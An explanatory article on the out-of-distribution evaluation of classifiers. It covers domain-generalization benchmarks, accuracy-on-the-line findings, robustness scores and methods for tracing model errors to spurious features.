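No method beat ERM by as much as one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best previously published averages on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. That comparison is less fair, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier researchers had.

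The choice of held-out domain affected scores far more than the choice of method. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 57.9% at one held-out camera location and 37.6% at another, while the nine methods' averages differed by at most about three points.

In the table, ERM scores 3.2 points higher with training-domain validation than with leaving a domain out, but most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues got better results at the new hospital by validating on a separate domain. Choosing settings by ID accuracy gave 98.7% at the training hospitals and 65.8% at the fifth, while choosing them by accuracy at the fourth hospital gave 93.2% and 70.3%. Results varied so much between runs that ten runs are only weak evidence of a difference. On the five other datasets they compared, the choice changed OOD scores by at most a little over a point.

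Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement. WILDS datasets often have dozens or thousands of fairly similar domains, so a model's performance on one unseen camera is a reasonable guide to its performance on another. DomainBed's datasets have between three and six domains, and a model that does well on cartoons may not do well on photographs.

### New kinds of input and changed cues

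*OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift that these comparisons mix, diversity shift and correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines a diversity shift as one that brings kinds of input absent from the training data while the process that generates the data stays the same, and a correlation shift as one in which a spurious correlation from the training data changes or reverses. For the cow classifier, photographs of cows and camels in snow would be a diversity shift, while photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass would be a correlation shift.

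In snow, a rule based on background would have no useful cue and would get about half the photographs right. A rule based on shape might also do badly if the training photographs had no pale outlines against white, so poor accuracy in snow doesn't by itself show that a model uses a shortcut. Reversing a cue can push a model that relies on it far below chance. ERM's 10% accuracy on reversed colours is therefore direct evidence of a shortcut, but the 70.3% at Camelyon17's fifth hospital is not.

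Applying these definitions to the datasets gives roughly the following division.

| Dataset | What is different at test time | Main kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour's link to the label reverses | correlation |
| Waterbirds, CelebA | minority combinations count as much as common ones | correlation |
| WILDS comments | mentions of a group no longer go with toxicity | correlation |
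| Rotated MNIST | new angles | diversity |
| PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet | new styles | diversity |
| Camelyon17 | new stain and equipment | diversity |
| BREEDS | new subclasses | diversity |
| Terra Incognita | new backgrounds, with a different mix of species | mostly diversity |

NICO++ has 88,866 photographs of 60 classes in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. It also tests for diversity shift when researchers hold out a whole context. It would test for correlation shift if certain objects were paired with certain contexts in training and those pairings changed at test time.

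*OoD-Bench* reports that most existing datasets are close to one pure type or the other, and that most methods do not perform equally well on both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which the domain changes how images relate to labels. The other six mostly test whether a model can handle unfamiliar pictures, so ERM's strong average is weak evidence about whether specialized methods can remove a shortcut. With the right settings, IRM beat ERM by 35 points on the reversed colours, but neither of DomainBed's legitimate selection rules found those settings.

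### Pretrained weights and the unseen domain

DomainBed's networks, apart from those for digits, start from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so a held-out domain of photographs is hardly unseen. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested how much this matters by comparing networks trained in full on the training domains with networks in which only the last layer was trained. Training only the last layer makes a network depend much more on what it learned from ImageNet.

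On Office-Home, updating only the last layer gave a better average than updating the whole network, 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, the two methods were about equal when the held-out domain was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%). On sketches, which look least like ImageNet, updating only the last layer scored 45.9% and updating everything scored 77.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that ImageNet pretraining leaks information about the test domains. Pretraining on web-scale data raises the same problem to a greater degree.

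One proposal is that researchers start from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels, and test each trained model on several unseen domains. Testing on several domains makes it harder to tune settings to the test. On one half of NICO++, using the test labels to choose settings gained 1.26 points when the settings had to suit one domain and 0.72 when they had to suit three.

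With self-supervised weights, updating the whole network beat updating only the last layer on Office-Home, 57.3% to 43.4%. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less leakage. But these weights were still trained on ImageNet's photographs, and the result could also mean that a single layer can't make good use of features learned without labels. The proposal also makes the test less like practice, as they acknowledge, because a developer who wants the best classifier will use the strongest pretrained weights available.

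They then reran ten methods, averaging over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet. Ranks out of ten are in brackets.

| Method | ResNet-50, labelled pretraining | ResNet-50, self-supervised | Vision transformer, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2% (4) | 65.2% (9) | 71.2% (9) |
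| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |

Some of the reshuffling is noise, since only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh with the vision transformer. SWAD's lead of two to three points over ERM in every column is more convincing, and it means DomainBed's original finding no longer holds for every method. SWAD looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect its error. Unlike CORAL, Fishr and SagNet, it isn't designed to make the network treat all the training domains alike.

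## Turning accuracies into a robustness score

A model can score well on OOD data because it avoids shortcuts or because it is a better classifier in general. To tell whether a training method made a model more robust, researchers need a score that accounts for its ID accuracy. The simplest is the generalization gap, ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy.

### The smallest gap and the most errors

On ImageNet-R's paintings and toys, the gap gives the wrong answer. Hendrycks and colleagues compared ten networks, including these four.

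| Model | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| with self-attention | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

A classifier that guessed at random would have no gap between its error on renditions and its error on ordinary photographs. The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap of the ten and the highest error on renditions. Its gap shrank because its error on ordinary photographs more than tripled. Self-attention lowered both errors but widened the gap slightly, because it lowered the error on photographs a little more.

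Ranking models by OOD accuracy has a different problem, which Taori and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test only because it started ten points ahead.

### Relative and effective robustness

Taori and colleagues propose two scores to use together. Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some robustness method, to the same model f trained without it:

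τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f.

Effective robustness compares a model's OOD accuracy with what other models of the same ID accuracy achieve:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

The function β is a baseline curve that Taori and colleagues fit to 78 standard ImageNet models, which had no special robustness training and no extra data. Before fitting, they convert each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the converted accuracies then lie close to a straight line.

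Two standard networks are enough to show the calculation. On the photographs and renditions in the table, ResNet-50 is right 92.1% and 36.1% of the time, and the larger ResNet-152 is right 93.2% and 41.3% of the time. The line through these two points is

log-odds of β(x) = 1.356 × (log-odds of x) − 3.902.

ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix gets 92.0% of the photographs right, which is 2.442 in log-odds. The line then predicts log-odds of −0.59 for renditions, an accuracy of about 36%. The network's actual accuracy is 46.8%, so its effective robustness is about 11 points.

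The adversarially trained network classifies 74.9% of the photographs correctly. The line predicts that a network with that accuracy would score only 8% on renditions, but this one scores 31.4%, so its effective robustness is about 23 points. That figure is rough, because the line was drawn through two accurate networks and extended to a much weaker one, but a line through ResNet-50 with a slope of 1 would still predict only about 19%. The network's relative robustness is −4.7 points, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 36.1% on renditions. The network does better on renditions than its accuracy on photographs suggests, but anyone who needs to recognise renditions would do better without adversarial training.

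Taori and colleagues found the same combination in video. They compared each model's accuracy on the central frames of short clips with its accuracy on the frame in each clip where it did worst. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points for effective robustness and −8.5 for relative robustness on one of the two video datasets, and 4.9 and −0.7 on the other. A useful method should score above zero on both measures, but none of the 204 models had large values for both.

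### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy fairly well for standard models. The best-known evidence that it does comes from ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was built and estimated the drop at 3.6 points after correcting for them.

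The size of the gap is disputed, but the pattern across models is very regular. Taori and colleagues' line has an r² of 1.00 after rounding, so it accounts for almost all of the variation in the standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2. For ObjectNet, r² is 0.95.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how general this pattern is. They trained many different models on the same ID data, measured each model's accuracy on an ID and an OOD test set, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. Altogether they trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations.

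They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which is very similar to log-odds. The probit of an accuracy p is the z for which Φ(z) = p, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point of accuracy is harder to gain. An improvement from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25 on the probit scale, while one from 89% to 99% is 1.10. The trends were much straighter after rescaling.

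| Training data | OOD test | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite pictures | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

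Older methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression fell on the same lines as neural networks. On CIFAR-10, training for longer, changing the settings or using as little as 1% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line".

The pattern did not hold for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise or for Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with a held-out hospital. Among models with 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so differences between random seeds do not fully explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

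### Does the line mean that shortcuts are harmless?

A shortcut raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. If models differed mainly in how much they used shortcuts, those with the highest ID accuracy should have the lowest OOD accuracy, and the line should slope down. It usually slopes up, which could mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice and that developers should simply keep improving ID accuracy. DomainBed's finding that specialized methods barely beat ordinary training seems to support this interpretation. In an interview with Stanford HAI, machine learning researcher Olawale Salaudeen described a trend in the field of assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in deployment. Miller and colleagues, however, wrote that it was unclear whether raising ID accuracy is the only way, or even the best way, to raise OOD accuracy.

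*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which the models with the best ID accuracy did worse on OOD data. It also explains how earlier studies could have missed such cases by testing too narrow a selection of models. If all the models come from ordinary training, they may rely on the same shortcut to a similar degree, and the plot mostly shows which ones are better classifiers. The trade-off appears only if some models do not rely on the shortcut, and researchers who keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy will discard those.

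They also reproduce plots from an earlier study in which the pattern varied with the choice of domains. Networks trained on clip art and tested on sketches formed a rising line. Networks trained on the sketches in PACS and tested on its photographs formed a vertical line, because their ID accuracies were similar but their OOD accuracies were very different. The plot for one pair of wildlife cameras showed no clear trend.

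A falling line isn't proof of a shortcut either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data can produce one if the inputs also contain many irrelevant features. A model can use those features to memorise the wrong labels, which may do little harm until a shift changes the features.

### Tests that still reward the shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the rising lines reveal more about the benchmarks than about shortcuts. Consider two predictors trained on the same ID data. One is the best predictor that can use every feature, and the other is the best that can use only core features. An OOD test can expose shortcuts only if

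OOD accuracy of the all-features predictor < OOD accuracy of the core-features predictor.

If the inequality does not hold, the benchmark is unsuitable for this purpose, because a model that stopped using the shortcut would score lower on the test.

In the cow example, the all-features predictor is the background rule and the core-features predictor is the shape rule. A model that follows the background on some share w of the photographs and the shape on the rest scores 90 + 5w on the ID test. If the background agrees with the label in p% of the OOD photographs, the model scores 90 + (p − 90)w on the OOD test. As w varies, plotting OOD score against ID score gives a line with slope (p − 90)/5.

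| Agreement in the OOD test | Background rule | Shape rule | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 93% | 90% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | −8 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | −17 |

At 93% agreement, the background rule has lost two points but is still more accurate than the shape rule, so the test rewards the shortcut even though it is out-of-distribution. The line turns downward and the shape rule becomes more accurate only when agreement drops below 90%.

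In a companion paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) prove that a shift reveals reliance on spurious features if and only if the spurious correlation reverses on the OOD data or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough. They also prove that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions.

How far is far enough depends on how the best ID predictor combines the cues. Suppose that shape and background are each a number, positive on average for cows and negative for camels, with independent bell-curve noise. Let the average signal be m = 1.28 for shape and k = 1.64 for background, in units of the noise. Shape alone is then right 90% of the time and background alone 95%. The best ID rule adds up both cues, weighted by their signals, and is right about 98% of the time. If the background's signal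 changes to k′ in the OOD test, this rule's accuracy becomes

Φ((m² + k·k′) / √(m² + k²)),

while the accuracy of shape alone stays at Φ(m). The combined rule loses once k′ falls below m(√(m² + k²) − m)/k, which is about 0.63. At that point the background alone would still be right in 73% of the photographs. The correlation doesn't have to reverse, but it has to become a good deal weaker than in the first version of the example, where anything under 90% was enough.

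*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) compares regression models in a simulation. A model that used all features beat one that used only the causal feature as long as the other features kept their relation to the outcome, but the causal model won when that relation reversed in the test data. The paper uses this to explain the results of a 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt, because the relation barely changed in the datasets they examined.

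Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. This fits the distinction in *OoD-Bench*, since most of DomainBed's datasets introduce new kinds of input rather than changed correlations. It also gives another reason why ordinary training does well on DomainBed. If using every available correlation is the best strategy on a test, a method that discards some of them can't be expected to do better.

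A strong rising line is a warning sign that a test is poorly specified, but not proof. Suppose that in the cow test with 50% agreement, which does penalize the shortcut, every model follows the background on half the photographs. The models differ only in how accurately they read shapes on the other half, from 60% to 90%. Their ID scores run from 77.5% to 92.5% and their OOD scores from 55% to 70%, and the scores form a perfect rising line even though the test is well specified. An audit based on the line therefore has the weakness that Teney and colleagues identified, and needs models that differ in how much they use the shortcut.

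The same example shows a limit of effective robustness. All of these models lie on the baseline, so each has an effective robustness of zero, even though each follows the background half the time. The score measures whether a model is more robust than other comparable models, which may all share the same fault.

"Misspecified" is also a harsh word for a benchmark that may still predict performance well. Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism applies when researchers use such a benchmark to claim that a model is robust to shortcuts.

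For that claim, they recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and looking at each dataset separately, because averaging can hide the informative ones. They also suggest building new benchmarks from natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change many correlations in medical data at once without researchers having to guess which ones matter.

### Searching for images that reverse the trend

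A rising line over a whole test set can hide a group of images on which the trend runs the other way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to search for such groups. It works as follows:

1. Train a large number of varied models on the same ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
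2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S and give every OOD example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

   correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − sum of the weights)².

The first term pushes the correlation down, and the second keeps the subset close to the chosen size.
4. The researchers measured the final correlation on the 20% of models they had held out. They used 60% for the search and the other 20% to choose settings.

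They repeated this for many sizes and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table lists the largest subsets that met this threshold. Pearson correlation measures how closely the rescaled accuracies follow a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Dataset | Pearson, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
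|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

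In the most striking result, models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested on a fifth. Over all of the fifth collection's images, the correlation is strongly positive (0.86 in the main text). On 55,000 of them, it is −0.60 in the main text and −0.46 in the detailed results. With 30,000 images, it is −0.99.

PACS is close to a negative result, because its reversed subset holds only 6% of the images and barely meets the threshold, and using the models' ranks gives the opposite result. Using ranks also gives a conflicting result at Camelyon17's fifth hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using ranks leaves their conclusions unchanged, which is true for the X-rays but not for PACS or Camelyon17.

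### How much a large subset proves

The size of a reversed subset doesn't necessarily show how many cases a shortcut harmed. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. A shortcut need not have harmed three-quarters of the patients to produce that result, as the cow test with 93% agreement shows.

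| Photographs | Number | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background agrees, shape is clear | 837 | right | right |
| Background agrees, shape is unclear | 93 | right | wrong |
| Background misleads, shape is clear | 63 | wrong | right |
| Background misleads, shape is unclear | 7 | wrong | wrong |

The background rule gets 930 photographs right overall, and the shape rule gets 900. If 31 of the 93 photographs in the second row are removed, the shape rule leads by 900 to 899. The better ID model therefore does worse on the remaining 969 photographs, even though the background is misleading in only 70 of them. Most are photographs that both rules get right. Likewise, nearly every model may have given a correct answer for many patients in the X-ray subset.

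Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a reversed subset is not guaranteed to exist, even though the search can adjust tens of thousands of weights. If each model with higher ID accuracy correctly classified every image that the weaker models did, and more, no selection could reverse the trend, because no image would be classified correctly only by weaker models. Real models do not follow this pattern exactly, so a search could exploit their chance errors. A reversal found that way should not hold for new models, so the researchers test on models that the search did not use.

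They also tried a stricter split, with models from different architecture families, such as ResNets and vision transformers, for the search and the test. The correlations on the X-rays weakened but stayed negative, so the subset does not only reflect the quirks of one family.

Two other controls tested how the images were chosen. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, at 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so making the test smaller doesn't reverse the trend. The researchers also selected the images that the most models got wrong, to check whether OODSelect was merely collecting difficult cases. They describe the resulting correlations as near zero. That is correct for small subsets but not very informative, because accuracy varies little when almost no model gets any of the images right. On 7,500 X-rays, the correlation was −0.44 for the hardest images and −0.98 for those chosen by OODSelect,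 so difficulty may explain some of the reversal, but not most of it.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out. In a task with two answers, a model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly counts as wrong, so better models score lower on such images. New models would show the same reversal, whatever their architecture. But when the researchers tested models pretrained on images and text, without training them on these datasets, the correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Mislabelled images should have lowered the correlation for these models too, provided they could classify X-rays at all. The researchers don't take the result as a sign of robustness, since the two sets of images may be equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to these models.

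The X-rays come with medical records, which give some hints about what the selected patients have in common. "Pleural Other", a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full set. The two sets also differed in sex, race and presence of support devices by more than chance would explain. These differences are clues to a shortcut, but a seven-point difference is too small to identify one.

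For the other image datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest. For Terra Incognita, the models suggested frost, motion blur and glare, among other things, which are plausible for wildlife cameras. For VLCS, a collection of photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers concluded that the descriptions were unreliable and did not capture the link between features and labels. OODSelect can find images on which the usual trend reverses, but other methods are needed to find the feature responsible.

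## Tracing a low score to a spurious feature

A low OOD score indicates that something in the new data hurts the model, but not which feature is responsible. If the cow classifier does badly on new photographs, the cause could be the background, the camera or the animals' poses. Developers can test one suspected cue at a time or use software to look for patterns in the model's decisions.

| Procedure | Starts from a hypothesis? | Data needed | Access needed |
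|---|---|---|---|
| Split the data by the suspected cue | yes | correct answers and a record of the cue | predictions |
| Edit the cue and watch the prediction | yes | inputs that allow a clean edit | predictions |
| Search for groups, then inspect them | no | many examples and someone to interpret the groups | usually the model's internals |

### Splitting the data by what the shortcut would answer

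In the cow classifier's ID test, the background rule gets every photograph right when the background and label agree, and every photograph wrong when they don't. The shape rule scores 90% on both groups. A developer can compare scores on the two groups without new photographs if someone has recorded the backgrounds.

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, turned the idea into a standard measurement for question-answering models, which read a passage and pick out the words that answer a question. One suspected shortcut is to choose an answer close to words that also appear in the question. The procedure is as follows:

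1. Write a program that computes the suspected cue for each example, such as the number of words between the correct answer and the nearest question word.
2. Choose a threshold and split the examples into two groups, here "near" and "far".
3. Draw 800 examples at random from each group, score the model on them, and repeat this 100 times.
4. For each group, find the range that contains the middle 95% of scores, then measure the distance between the two ranges.

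If L and U are the lower and upper ends of each range, then

prediction bias = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁).

For example, if a model scores between 84% and 89% on the "near" group and between 75% and 80% on the "far" group, its prediction bias is 4 points, the gap between 80% and 84%. The midpoints of the ranges are 9 points apart, so the measure is conservative. The researchers partly offset this by searching for the threshold that gives the largest gap.

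A difference between the groups doesn't prove that the model uses the shortcut, because one group may be harder. Long answers, for example, are harder to mark off exactly. Mikula and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on people, using a dataset in which three annotators had answered each question. Of the seven cues they studied, only answer length considerably affected people's performance, and most models depended on it about as much as people did.

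A training method can also shrink the difference by making the model worse on the easier group. To catch this, the researchers report accuracy on the harder group alongside the prediction bias.

### Editing one feature

Editing an input avoids the problem of unequal difficulty, because the developer compares two versions of the same example. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. In some training sets, they added a hospital's tag to every X-ray from the pre-puberty class. They then measured how strongly a network relied on the tag:

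spurious score = P(prediction is "pre-puberty" with the tag, given that it was something else without the tag).

Suppose the network has placed 100 X-rays without the tag in classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers treated a network as relying on a cue if the score was above 0.85, and as relying on none if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers. The watermark test that exposed ImageNet's carton shortcut worked in much the same way.

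The method also suits models that take numbers instead of pictures as input. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses partial dependence plots to look for inputs where a prostate cancer model's prediction moves in the wrong direction. Each plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies.

An edit is informative only if it changes the suspected cue and nothing else. It is easy to add a tag to an X-ray without changing the rest of the image, but harder to change a face's apparent gender without also changing the hair.

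Software can also propose the edits, so the developer doesn't need a hypothesis. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for parts of a picture whose removal pushes the classifier toward a rival class, such as from "goose" to "coot". Other programs use an image generator to change a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. The edited picture is called a counterfactual.

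Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a classifier to recognise smiles from photographs in which smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. In one counterfactual, strengthening the watermark without altering the mouth changed the classifier's answer to "smiling". Counterfactuals require a good image generator and someone who can tell whether the object itself has changed, which is difficult to judge in images such as microscope slides.

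### Searching for groups and reading heatmaps

When developers don't suspect a particular feature, they can search for groups of examples that the model handles in a similar way. A search such as OODSelect doesn't identify the feature behind a group, so many developers look for it with heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its estimated importance to the model's answer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, one way to make a heatmap, starts from the network's output and works backward. Each unit passes its relevance R to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions:

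Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. A unit that supplied three-quarters of another's input receives three-quarters of its relevance. The process ends at the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original output.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. A person then looks at each group and tries to work out what decision rule it represents. Delzer and Bender tried this on images of the digit zero, half of them coloured red, and got two clear groups, one where the network had used the colour and one where it had used the digit's shape.

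Heatmaps work less well when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in medical images and dog photographs: a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation, one that measures a model's sensitivity to a named concept and one that lists the most influential training images. Heatmaps and the concept method could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew about them in advance, but were less effective for the blur. None of the three methods reliably revealed an unknown cue, partly because a heatmap can't highlight a tag in an X-ray that doesn't have one.

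Heatmaps also sometimes falsely suggested that a model relied on a cue. This error is more worrying for a developer trying to explain a low score, because they may blame the wrong feature.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who didn't know about the planted cues failed to detect the faulty models with any of the explanations. For those who knew, only the concept method helped, and only when the cues were visible.

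Heatmaps based on gradients can also be unstable. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and in a complicated network this response can differ sharply between nearly identical images. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) cites earlier findings that changes too small to see can alter such a heatmap drastically while the prediction stays the same. I would therefore use a heatmap to suggest a possible spurious feature, then test it by splitting the data or editing the input.

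### A 2026 comparison of finding and fixing shortcuts

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy and five repair methods on small image datasets with strong shortcuts. The tasks included recognising smiles, blond hair, tumours and the growth stage of ovarian follicles. Eight of the nine dataset versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In these versions, each rare combination of label and cue made up 1% of the images, so there were only eight of each for training and two for validation.

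SpRAy produced usable labels for the planted cue in five of the nine versions. It was almost perfect on an artificial task where the cue was a bright or dark background, but failed on both versions of the hair task, where the cue was gender. In one version of the smile task, it placed 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, only six of which belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They already knew which cue to look for, and they doubt a developer without this knowledge could get the same results.

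SpRAy grouped some tumour images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and some celebrity photographs by background colour. In one version of the tumour data, the black bar happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue. SpRAy may therefore have found real shortcuts that nobody had planted, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

The repair methods differ in what they change:

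- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO, as before, gives more weight to groups with high loss.
- P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, then removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates counterfactuals and asks an expert whether the object's class really changed. If it didn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

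The table shows accuracy averaged first over the groups in each dataset version, with every group counting equally, and then over the versions.

| Method | All nine versions, true labels | Five versions, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
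| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, but the comparison favours it. It used a network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert, which gave it information the other methods lacked. DFR had to reuse training images that the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly, which left DFR little to correct. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. On one version of the tumour task, CFKD brought no improvement, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

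Choosing settings was a problem for most of the methods. When a group has only two validation images, getting one more right raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A search through many settings can easily find one that gets both images right by luck. On one version of the hair task, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied near the start of the network, but test accuracy was highest when it was applied near the middle.

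### Does a high OOD score mean less reliance on shortcuts?

Developers who use OOD scores to choose a model often assume that the best-scoring model relies least on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset of questions about short passages. Five were among the most downloaded models of their kind, and the researchers trained the other five.

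They first ranked the models by accuracy on SQuAD's validation set and on five OOD datasets. They then used the splitting method to rank the models by their reliance on five known shortcuts: words shared with the question, closeness to question words, matching rare keywords, answer length, and picking the first name or place that fits the question. They measured reliance as the percentage of accuracy a model loses when the shortcut doesn't work, and averaged each model's rank over the five shortcuts to get the final ranking.

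To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Apart from a small correction for ties, it is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Ten models make 45 pairs. TriviaQA and the shortcut ranking put 40 pairs in the same order and four in the opposite order, with one tie. The rank correlation is 0.81 after correcting for the tie. Identical rankings would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

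The first and last columns of numbers below come from the paper. The two in the middle are calculated from its published scores.

| Test set | Agreement with shortcut ranking | Pairs in opposite order | Agreement without answer length | Reliance of a model trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 | 0.63 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 | 0.58 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 | 3.1% |
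| SQuAD (the ID test) | 0.70 | 6 | 0.75 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 | 0.11 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 20 | 0.18 | 3.2% |

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were much worse indicators of shortcut reliance than the ordinary ID test. A developer would have learned almost nothing about a model's use of these shortcuts from its NaturalQuestions score.

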